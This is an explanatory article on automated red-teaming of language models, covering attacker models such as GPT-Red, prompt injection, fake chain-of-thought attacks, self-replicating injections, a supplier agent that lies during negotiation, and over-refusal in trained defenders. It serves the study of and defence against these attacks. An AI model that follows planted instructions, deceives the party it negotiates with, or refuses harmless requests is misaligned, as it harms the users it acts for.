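# Automated red-teaming by attacker models as preparation for hostile agents

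## What attacker models, defenders and hostile agents are

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, one language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes attacks against another. Developers prompt or train this attacker model to make the other model, the defender, fail. The defender has to resist the attacks and still complete a legitimate task. In adversarial training, developers then use the results to train the defender, rewarding it for both.

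Such training is most obviously aimed at people who try to misuse a chatbot and people who plant instructions where an AI agent will read them. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email, running code or making payments. It is less clear whether the same training protects a released model from another AI agent that writes to it, adapts to its replies and tries to get something from it. This question now matters in practice. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that current agents work well with other agents they can treat as tools but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. It adds that agents have had limited exposure to senders who try to exploit them, since most applications test a model on fulfilling its user's requests.

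### From human testers to trained attackers

People did most of the early red-teaming by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) released 38,961 such attacks on Anthropic's models. Hand-written attacks are expensive, which limits their number and variety, so *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a language model to write the attacks.

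The DeepMind system had three parts. An attacker model wrote a question, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) answered it, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the answer was offensive. The team tried four ways of generating questions with the attacker. The simplest was to prompt it for a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 3.7% of them, about 18,000, got an offensive reply. The team next showed the attacker examples of its own questions, favouring the successful ones, then trained it to imitate its successful questions, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning.

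In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. Here the attacker's reward increased with the probability the classifier assigned to the reply being offensive.

The most successful version of the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found one question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, and kept asking it. Perez and colleagues could limit this repetition by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from its original way of writing, but fewer attacks then succeeded. A defender trained on the repetitive questions would presumably learn to handle questions about invisibility and little else. Researchers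 have been working on this tradeoff between the success and variety of attacks ever since.

The attacker model found some attacks that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur at all in a comparison set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The paper treats a test that draws no harmful replies as evidence of low risk only for the kind of question tested. In one experiment, the attacker and the chatbot conversed for up to eight messages each, and the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the hostile conversations went on. The team only prompted the attacker for these conversations and did not train it, so this first look at conversational attack does not show what a trained attacker could do.

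Later work at OpenAI used the method to generate training data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that planted instructions in web search results, then trained the defender to answer as it would have without the planted text. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed the repetition problem by having a language model produce many different goals, each with its own test of success, and rewarding the attacker for attacks unlike its earlier ones. The largest published effort of this kind is *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacker trained against a population of defenders that were learning at the same time.

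### Jailbreaks, injections and the ranking of instructions

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The injection is direct if the sender puts it in the chat, as when a customer gets a translation service to do some other job. It is indirect if it is in content the model reads during a task, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox.

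*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. This rule is useful, but it leaves out direct injection, in which the user attacks the developer's instructions. Injections also don't have to look like commands. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by con artists.

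Developers train models to resist injections mainly by teaching them the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that determines whose instructions prevail. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) call it a "trust-ordered policy" for resolving conflicts in *IH-Challenge*. Wallace and colleagues, who proposed the hierarchy in 2024, compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, because the models gave a stranger's text as much weight as the developer's. Their remedy was to train models to follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a developer's car-sales bot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, since that fits the developer's instructions. If the customer orders it to sell a car for one dollar, the bot should ignore the order or, failing that, refuse.

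A model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be immune to injection but almost useless. This failure is called over-refusal, which means rejecting legitimate requests or information because they resemble an attack. A defender can develop this problem when training rewards resistance too much.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. The trouble is in the word "cases", which may mean attempts, conversations or whole scenarios. An attempt is one complete try at an attack, and it may start a fresh session. A turn is one message and its reply within a conversation. (Some papers count each message as a turn, which doubles their figures.) Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common version of the ASR counts a goal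 as achieved if any of the allowed attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, although no single attempt has become any better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) does the same calculation for 392 attempts and gets 98%. A paper that allows 392 attempts therefore measures something different from a paper that allows one, even though both use the same name for it.

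An attack's measured success rate depends on how success is judged. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a second model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

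The formula also assumes that the attacker does not learn from earlier attempts. An adaptive attack breaks that assumption because the attacker revises it in response to the defender's earlier replies. Nasr and colleagues use the term more strictly, for an attacker who tailors the whole strategy to a particular defence and devotes substantial resources to it. They contrast this with the usual practice of testing a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. In either sense of the term, a low ASR against a fixed collection is little evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to its replies.

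### Three routes to a model

An adversary can reach a model as its user, through text in the data it reads, or as a peer agent, which is another AI agent that exchanges messages with the model but has no authority over it. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) distinguish these routes to isolate the third, which they study as "Tag-Along" attacks.

| Route | Who sends the message | What authority it has | Whether the defender may ignore it |
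|---|---|---|---|
| User | The person or program the model is serving | Real but limited: the developer's rules and the model-maker's rules prevail | No. It may refuse the request, but it owes an answer |
| Text in data | Whoever wrote the web page, email or file | None, unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some | It may ignore any instructions and use only the facts its task needs |
| Peer agent | Another AI agent, often working for someone else | None by default | It may ignore orders, but has to read and answer the messages to do its task |

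The first two rows follow the order of authority in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer who builds a product on the model, and the user. Tool output and quoted or untrusted text have no authority unless someone higher in the order grants it.

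The peer agent fits less neatly, because that version has message roles for the system, developer, user, assistant and tools, but none for a peer. The software around the model therefore decides which role a peer's words arrive in. If they arrive as the output of a messaging tool, they carry no authority. But the user role is also a catch-all for data, and if a developer pastes a peer's words into it without marking them as a quotation, the ranking, read literally, gives them the authority of a user.

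Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude models, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from everyone else in the conversation. The others include "non-principal agents", such as an AI agent negotiating for a different person. Claude need not follow such an agent's instructions. It should be courteous if the other agent is, and may treat the agent with suspicion once it is clearly acting with ill intent.

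Both documents settle how to treat a peer's commands, but not how to treat its claims. Wallace and colleagues could train the 2024 model to answer as if a planted instruction were absent because the user's question still had a correct answer without it. But an agent can't negotiate if it ignores everything the other side says. Nellessen and Kachman call this "functional necessity" and say that attacks by a peer exploit it. For example, an agent arranging a meeting has to read what the other party writes about the meeting.

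### A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent

Suppose a firm wants 200 office chairs. It gives a purchasing agent a $50,000 budget and permission to make payments. The agent writes to a supplier, whose own agent replies.

In one version of the story, the supplier's agent sends a single message ordering the purchasing agent to transfer the whole budget at once. This is a crude prompt injection. The sender has no authority and the payment serves none of the firm's stated purposes, so a defender that has learned the instruction hierarchy has enough information to decline.

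In the other version, the two agents bargain for twenty turns over price, quantities, fabric and delivery dates. The supplier's agent opens at $240 a chair and lowers the price slightly. At the twelfth turn it falsely says that its only serious rival, which charges $190, has just raised its price to $260. The purchasing agent agrees to $230 a chair, pays $46,000, and reports that it completed the purchase under budget. The firm has lost $8,000 compared with the rival's price, although its agent never followed an unauthorised instruction or made a payment outside its powers.

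The supplier's agent in the second version is a hostile agent: a peer agent whose goal, given or acquired, is served by making the defender act against the interests of the defender's user. Nobody needs to have built it to attack anything. Its owner may have told it to get a good price, and it may have started lying on its own. The boundary with ordinary hard bargaining is unavoidably blurred, because the purchasing agent wants price information from suppliers and much of what they say is true. If it dismissed every statement from a supplier, it would never be cheated, but it could not buy anything either. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inter-Agent Influence* that influence between agents is often benign or even desirable. They would class the false price as deception, which they distinguish from persuasion by argument and coercion by threat.

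Negotiations of this kind already take place. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement bargaining between language models, cites a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. It also describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' agents traded real belongings without human involvement. The more capable agents got better prices both when buying and when selling. In the study's own experiments, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and needed about three rounds on average, so a twenty-turn negotiation is long by current standards.

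The haggle differs from the order to pay in several ways, and resistance learned against the order might carry over despite some of these differences but not others. A supplier's agent that fails today can open a new conversation tomorrow or approach a hundred other buyers, so even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. The false price also arrives after eleven turns of harmless talk, which a defender that has practised only on single hostile messages has not prepared for. Finally, the defender has to answer the supplier to get the chairs, whereas it can discard a suspicious web page and look for another.

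The last is the sender's own goal. An attacker model in training is rewarded when the defender fails, so all its messages tend towards causing that failure. The supplier's agent is trying to make a sale. It will be honest unless dishonesty sells better, and for most of the twenty turns nothing distinguishes it from a supplier worth dealing with.

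## How an attacker model learns to produce attacks

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, after more than a year of work. It used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses it to test other models and to write attacks for their training. The attacks those models learn to resist therefore depend on what GPT-Red can do and on how they encounter it.

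### From scored guesses to rehearsed attacks

Earlier attacker models learned mostly from scores. In the 2024 system of Beutel and colleagues, the attacker made several attempts at the same goal. It could see its earlier attacks and whether each had succeeded, but not the defender's replies, so when an attack failed it had little information to guide the next attempt.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained against the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can click and type for the user. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised and retested the draft, often several times, before submitting a final version. One resulting attack was an email planted in a user's inbox.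 When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker had better information than a real one would.

In March 2026 Guo and colleagues built rehearsal into a defender's training. Their attacker had a fixed number of tries at each task, and the defender trained only on the message it finally chose. The attacker was frozen, so it did not learn from one task to the next, but its attacks still got harder over time because it rehearsed against a defender that kept improving. GPT-Red combines this kind of rehearsal with an attacker that also learns.

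### One round of GPT-Red's training

Wallace and colleagues start with models that are already good at step-by-step reasoning and put them through the same round repeatedly. We illustrate their steps below using the purchasing agent from the office-chair example as the defender.

1. The training system picks a task and one of several defender models. Here the task is to compare the quotes in the firm's inbox.
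2. It picks a place where the defender will read outside text, and a goal for the attacker. The place might be the body of one supplier's email, and the goal might be to make the agent send the firm's bank details to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
4. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks that the attack keeps to the rules, for instance on length and format. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
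5. The system inserts the final attack into the email and lets the defender carry on from there.
6. It scores both models. The attacker earns its reward if the agent sends the bank details. The defender earns its own by resisting and by finishing the comparison of quotes.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to what they did and what they earned.

The scoring in step 6 also penalizes the defender for over-refusing, so an agent that stops work at the first odd email loses reward.

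In step 3, GPT-Red saves a draft attack to a file and passes the file to a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool returns what the defender did, along with verdicts from other language models acting as judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file, or write a script that tests many versions at once. In one published example, the defender had to report the first European car brand named in a message, and GPT-Red's goal was to make it report the wrong one. GPT-Red ran five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the other worked once, so it submitted one of the four.

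Wallace and colleagues discard all these trial runs. The defender whose behaviour counts has seen none of the drafts, and it normally meets one finished attack in the middle of its work. The attacker therefore learns to adapt to a particular defender, while the defender learns only to resist the resulting attacks. It gets little practice at noticing that somebody is probing it, or at resisting a series of attempts that it can remember.

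### How a reward changes the attacker

Wallace and colleagues say only that they update the models by reinforcement learning, and do not name the algorithm. A common choice for attackers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use for attacker and defender alike. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and the algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage" that depends on how it did compared with the rest of the group:

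advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Suppose the attacker makes four attempts and one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then makes the word choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

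Under this formula, a rare success counts for more than a common one. If three of the four attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, the algorithm sets every advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from goals at which it always succeeds or always fails. Self-play helps with goals at which it always succeeds, because a defender that is also learning will get better at stopping those attacks.

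Each GPT-Red attempt includes its rehearsals, so training can also reward good rehearsing. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, but it now uses the rehearsal tool more than GPT-5.5 does and succeeds more often with the same number of calls, which is some evidence that training did reward good rehearsing.

### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model describes what an attacker can see, change and try. In GPT-Red's threat model, the attacker controls a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few files that carry no special authority. It has black-box access to the defender, so it can send inputs and observe the results but cannot look inside the network. Often it also gets token likelihoods, the probabilities that the defender gave to each word or piece of a word, which can show that a failed attack came close to working.

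A peer agent in deployment, such as the supplier's agent, is usually in a different position:

| | GPT-Red in training | Peer agent in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | One tool response or a few unprivileged files | All of its own messages, but usually nothing else |
| What it knows beforehand | Typically the user's latest message and the text it will edit or replace | Whatever the defender or public sources reveal |
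| How it can practise | A limited number of tries on the defender, usually from the same starting point | On the live conversation, where the defender can remember failed tries |
| What it sees after a try | Sometimes everything the defender did, and often token likelihoods | The defender's reply |
| How long it has | Usually one inserted text | As long as the defender keeps answering |

GPT-Red has much better information than most peer agents would, because it practised on the defender itself and saw how close each attempt came. A determined peer could get some of this information by finding out which model the other side uses and renting access to it. GPT-Red did something similar when it rehearsed in a simulation before attacking the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

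The peer controls much more of the exchange than GPT-Red does. It can ask questions to find out what the defender wants, tell the truth for a while, and choose when to attack. GPT-Red's text has to work at the point where the training system inserts it, whatever the defender has already done.

The goals differ too. Wallace and colleagues list leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting files as typical goals for indirect injections. The user never authorised any of these actions, whereas the supplier's agent tries to get the buyer to make its intended purchase at a worse price. In one type of task, GPT-Red may replace an image that the defender retrieves, such as a scanned document, but it must preserve the facts needed to answer the user's question. This rule makes sense for testing planted instructions, since the defender could not finish its task without those facts. It also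 excludes the supplier's method, which was to falsify a fact the task depended on.

### Why attackers settle on a few tricks

The attacker that kept asking about invisibility in 2022 was an early case of a general problem. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Beutel and colleagues measured both the success and the variety of attacks. When they trained an attacker on success alone, 96% of its jailbreak attempts succeeded, but it scored only 0.02 for variety. An untrained attacker that followed a prompt scored 0.24 for variety, and 1% of its attempts succeeded.

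To get both success and variety, the researchers multiplied several rewards together, so that high scores on some could not make up for a very low score on another. The rewards covered success, closeness to a varied set of examples, difference in style from the attacker's own earlier attacks, and length, since the attacker could otherwise pad its attacks to look more varied. This version succeeded in 79% of attempts with a variety score of 0.14. It recovered about half of the lost variety, although results differed a good deal between training runs. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding variety directly produced more varied attacks that worked better on unfamiliar goals, but that some settings made training collapse for reasons the researchers could not explain.

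The advantage formula helps explain the narrowing. Suppose flattery works 60% of the time and false urgency 50%. Flattery gets the higher average advantage, so the attacker uses it more. The group mean then rises towards 60%, which lowers the average advantage of false urgency even though it still works 50% of the time. The reward doesn't offset this because it depends only on whether an attack succeeds, not on which tactic it uses.

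Experiments with small open models fit this account. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other three times, rewarding the attacker only for success. After 24 updates, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, measured by how much their attacks on the same goal differed in meaning. Their success rates rose over the same period.

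Tava then looked for the cause in a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). Attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, which consistently encouraged the attacker to stay close to what had worked. By the end of one run, more than 80% of its attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. The attacker had nearly abandoned methods that still worked about half the time, so a defender training against it would rarely have seen them.

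In Tava's experiment, a defender that kept learning only delayed the attacker's narrowing to favourite tricks, although such a defender might be expected to prevent it by making each trick stop working. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against a learning defender and 50% against a frozen one. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. Tava ran each condition only once and updated the defender lightly, so stronger defender training might preserve more variety.

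Wallace and colleagues train the attacker against many defenders, mainly to keep it from settling on a narrow class of attacks, as it often did in their preliminary experiments with a single defender. When defenders resist different attacks, a trick that beats one will fail on another, so the attacker does better by looking for each defender's particular weakness. To check this, the team trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

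This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because an attacker that had learned one narrow type of attack for each of the nine defenders would produce the same result. The paper doesn't measure how the variety of attacks differs between one defender and many. It also describes several earlier attackers as specialising in a single class of attack, so narrowing was evidently common in OpenAI's runs. Combining attacks from several such runs also adds variety, and OpenAI does this in some of its tests.

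The strength of the defenders matters as well as their number. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when the organisers reran them on the other models. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models never worked on Opus. If the same holds for attacker models, one that practises only on weak defenders will learn attacks that fail against strong ones.

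### How strong the attacker becomes

Rehearsal improves attacks even without training. Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker model a fixed number of queries to a defender. The attacker either wrote independent attacks or sent them in sequence, revising as it went. Revising produced a higher attack success rate (ASR), measured as the share of tasks in which at least one attack succeeded, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

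Attackers from later stages of self-play did better than earlier ones against nearly all defenders, whichever stage the defenders came from. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current method, and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions and moved on to more elaborate attacks.

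The best known of these is the fake chain of thought, in which the planted text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning. The defender mistakes the text for its own earlier thinking and acts on it. OpenAI considers this an independent discovery, though another team found a very similar attack around the same time. Human attackers had found it too, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 tactics that Dziemian and colleagues identified in their competition. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a more unusual find, which OpenAI disclosed in September. Simulated agents copied some of GPT-Red's injections into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads.

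Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a replica of the human competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. They report that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

Some conditions favoured the human competitors and others favoured GPT-Red. The humans could rehearse too, because they saw each response immediately and could try repeatedly before asking for a verdict. They also saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, whereas GPT-Red typically sees much less of it. But they did not know which model they were attacking, and they divided their efforts among 13 models, of which GPT-5.1 joined late and received the fewest attempts. GPT-Red had already trained against a series of OpenAI's models. In most of the competition's scenarios, a successful attack also had to make the agent's final reply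 hide what had happened. Many attacks that triggered the harmful action failed to do this, so the two figures are comparable only if the replica applied the same requirement to GPT-Red in the same way.

The 13% is hard to interpret because it matches neither the share of scenarios in which people beat GPT-5.1 nor the share of human attempts that succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, and their collection contains 109 against GPT-5.1, so those must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios. People therefore beat GPT-5.1 in at least 32% of all scenarios, and in a larger share of those in which they could attack it. As for individual attempts, no model's rate in the competition was above 8.5%. The replica may have used only some of the scenarios, or averaged the human results in another way.

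GPT-Red is probably the stronger attacker on tasks of this type, but 84 to 13 is not a reliable measure of how much stronger. A comparison with GPT-5.5 is fairer because both models ran in the same replica. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without rehearsing, it did about as well as the people. It improved substantially once it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from rehearsal, which any capable model with access to the defender can do, and part comes from its training. The two models also attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

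Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not mean that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of situations or classes of attack that it would not consider. *MIT Technology Review's Meet GPT-Red* reports that people still find attacks that it misses. One of OpenAI's responses is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and have it work out variations. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told the magazine that it is "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". This division of labour fits the evidence on narrowing, which suggests that a trained attacker is better at perfecting a method than at looking for a different one.

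### Attacks that take a conversation

The comparison with people covered only attacks that consist of a single planted text. In the competition, the agent took one turn, during which it could use its tools several times, and nobody could reply to it to continue the exchange.

In part of its jailbreak training, GPT-Red steers a conversation over several turns, for example from ordinary debugging towards malware, before making the harmful request. In some tasks, the rehearsal tool also lets it build up a conversation with the defender turn by turn. But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, and they plan to add more. MIT Technology Review, which spoke to three of GPT-Red's creators, reports that the model is not good at working out attacks that need a back-and-forth between attacker and target, and that human attackers would have few problems with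 these.

The supplier's late lie about its rival's price was an attack of this kind. To invent it, GPT-Red would need to plan several messages ahead and adjust the plan after each reply. Defenders trained on its attacks have presumably had less practice resisting such a plan than resisting a single planted text.

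## What defenders gain from training on generated attacks

*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, describes pairing an automated attacker with adversarial training as now common practice. An attacker model finds injections that work on the defender across many tasks, and the developer trains the defender on them. Earlier defences were trained on injections that people wrote by hand or generated from templates.

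*CoDeL* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, and in each round the defender works on conversations with and without attacks. A model can earn any reward for resisting attacks by doing nothing, and training on tasks without attacks guards against this.

### Why resistance alone is the wrong reward

Suppose half of the training cases contain an attack, the other half are ordinary requests, and the defender gets one point for each case it handles correctly. Its average score is

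score = ½ × (share of attacks resisted) + ½ × (share of ordinary requests completed)

When half the cases contain attacks, a defender that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does one that obeys everything. A defender that resists 90% of attacks and helps with 90% of ordinary requests scores 0.9, so training favours it. If 95% of the cases contained attacks, refusing everything would score 0.95 and beat the more useful defender, and if all of them did, it would score 1.

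*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The defence eliminated nearly all harmful answers, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Injection tasks have some protection against over-refusal, because the attack arrives together with the user's request, and Wallace and colleagues withhold reward from a defender that abandons that request. But in a jailbreak, the harmful request is the whole task and refusing it is correct, so the developer has to add harmless requests separately.

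In Self-RedTeam, a method that Liu and colleagues propose, one model plays both attacker and defender, starting from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. As attacker, it disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files, look suspicious. As defender, it earns reward for giving no harmful answer, and more for refusing only the harmful requests. The attacker's reward is the reverse, so it can also earn reward by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

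In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to making the attacker's and defender's rewards exact opposites, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker is a separate model that wins by getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The judge, another language model, picks the better of two responses, because such judges are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them.

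### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red wrote, then tested the model in several ways. The figures from these tests are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | What training left out | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 0.05% of attempts succeeded | The test environments | GPT-Red |
| Indirect injections in the replica of the human competition | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | The competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, with rehearsal |
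| Fake chain of thought, sent directly | Resisted 95.9% of attacks, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | The particular attacks, but not the method | An attacker trained by OpenAI that specialised in the method |
| Indirect injections from held-out sets | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks | Strong attacks, whole datasets or a whole domain | GPT-Red and OpenAI's held-out tasks |

The last row covers three kinds of test, none of which GPT-5.6 trained on. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire domain of agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs programs. Resistance rose on all three kinds of test during training, which is good evidence that some of what GPT-5.6 learned carries over to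 new settings.

The failure rates in these tests were still between 11% and nearly 50%, far above the 0.05% for direct injections. The attacks' unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the gap. Some of the held-out attacks were chosen for their strength, indirect injections differ from direct ones, and labelling errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of the tests. Even so, the 0.05% rate clearly does not describe GPT-5.6's resistance in general.

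The comparison with GPT-5.1 is also limited because it does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had substantial training in the instruction hierarchy but none on attacks from strong automated attackers, and the two models differ in many other ways. Still, the jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is too large to dismiss. OpenAI checked for over-refusal and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, so the improvement does not seem to come from refusing more work.

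A more serious problem is that GPT-Red often supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. A new scenario changes where the attack appears, but GPT-Red may still use the same methods. Attacks written by people help check for this. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the collection from the human competition, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. However, these attacks were old, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

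GPT-5.6 had a perfect score on attacks from 2025 but did worse on newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 1,810 attacks from arenas held in 2026 by the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, was 27.0%. If attempts are independent, that corresponds to a success rate of at least 2% per attempt.

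### Whether the attacker has to learn

Comparing successive products cannot show which part of the training helped. Wallace and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. In each task, an attacker tried to make the defender violate higher-ranked instructions. They compared three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that followed a prompt, a frozen model that could also practice attacks on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant.

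Experiments on open models also suggest a benefit, but its size varies. Paulus and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, against an attacker that learned, and another against an attacker that learned only to produce attacks in the right format. They tested both on three public collections of jailbreak prompts. Training against the learning attacker rather than the format-only one lowered the share of prompts that succeeded from 16.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and from 15.0% to 10.3% on DAN, but only from 5.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench.

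The judge made a bigger difference than the attacker in this experiment. When the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on WildJailbreak, 20.7% on DAN and 14.1% on HarmBench, even though the attacker was learning. Training against a strong attacker does little to improve a defender that can earn its reward by exploiting a poor judge.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them, but 50.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks still worked on it, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, the two methods did about equally well, with 10.6% of attacks succeeding after self-play and 10.4% after training on fixed attacks.

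The paper also gives a theoretical argument for self-play. Suppose training reached an equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender could do better by changing its behaviour. The defender can always refuse, which earns it zero, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, which earns the defender a negative reward, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt. So at equilibrium every answer must be safe, at least according to the reward model. Actual training fell well short of this, with 37.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks still working.

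### The cost in helpfulness

WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it can measure over-refusal. The table gives results before and after training, as shares of prompts. The two papers used different grading methods, so the changes within a row are more informative than differences between papers.

| Method and defender | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
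|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

Most of these are worthwhile trade-offs, but AdvGame's Llama model refused three in ten harmless requests. Its score under the equal-mix formula still rises from 0.70 to 0.82 because the extra resistance outweighs the lost help. An average can therefore improve while the model becomes noticeably more annoying to use. On another test, XSTest, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Its over-refusal seems to be worst on requests deliberately written to look like attacks.

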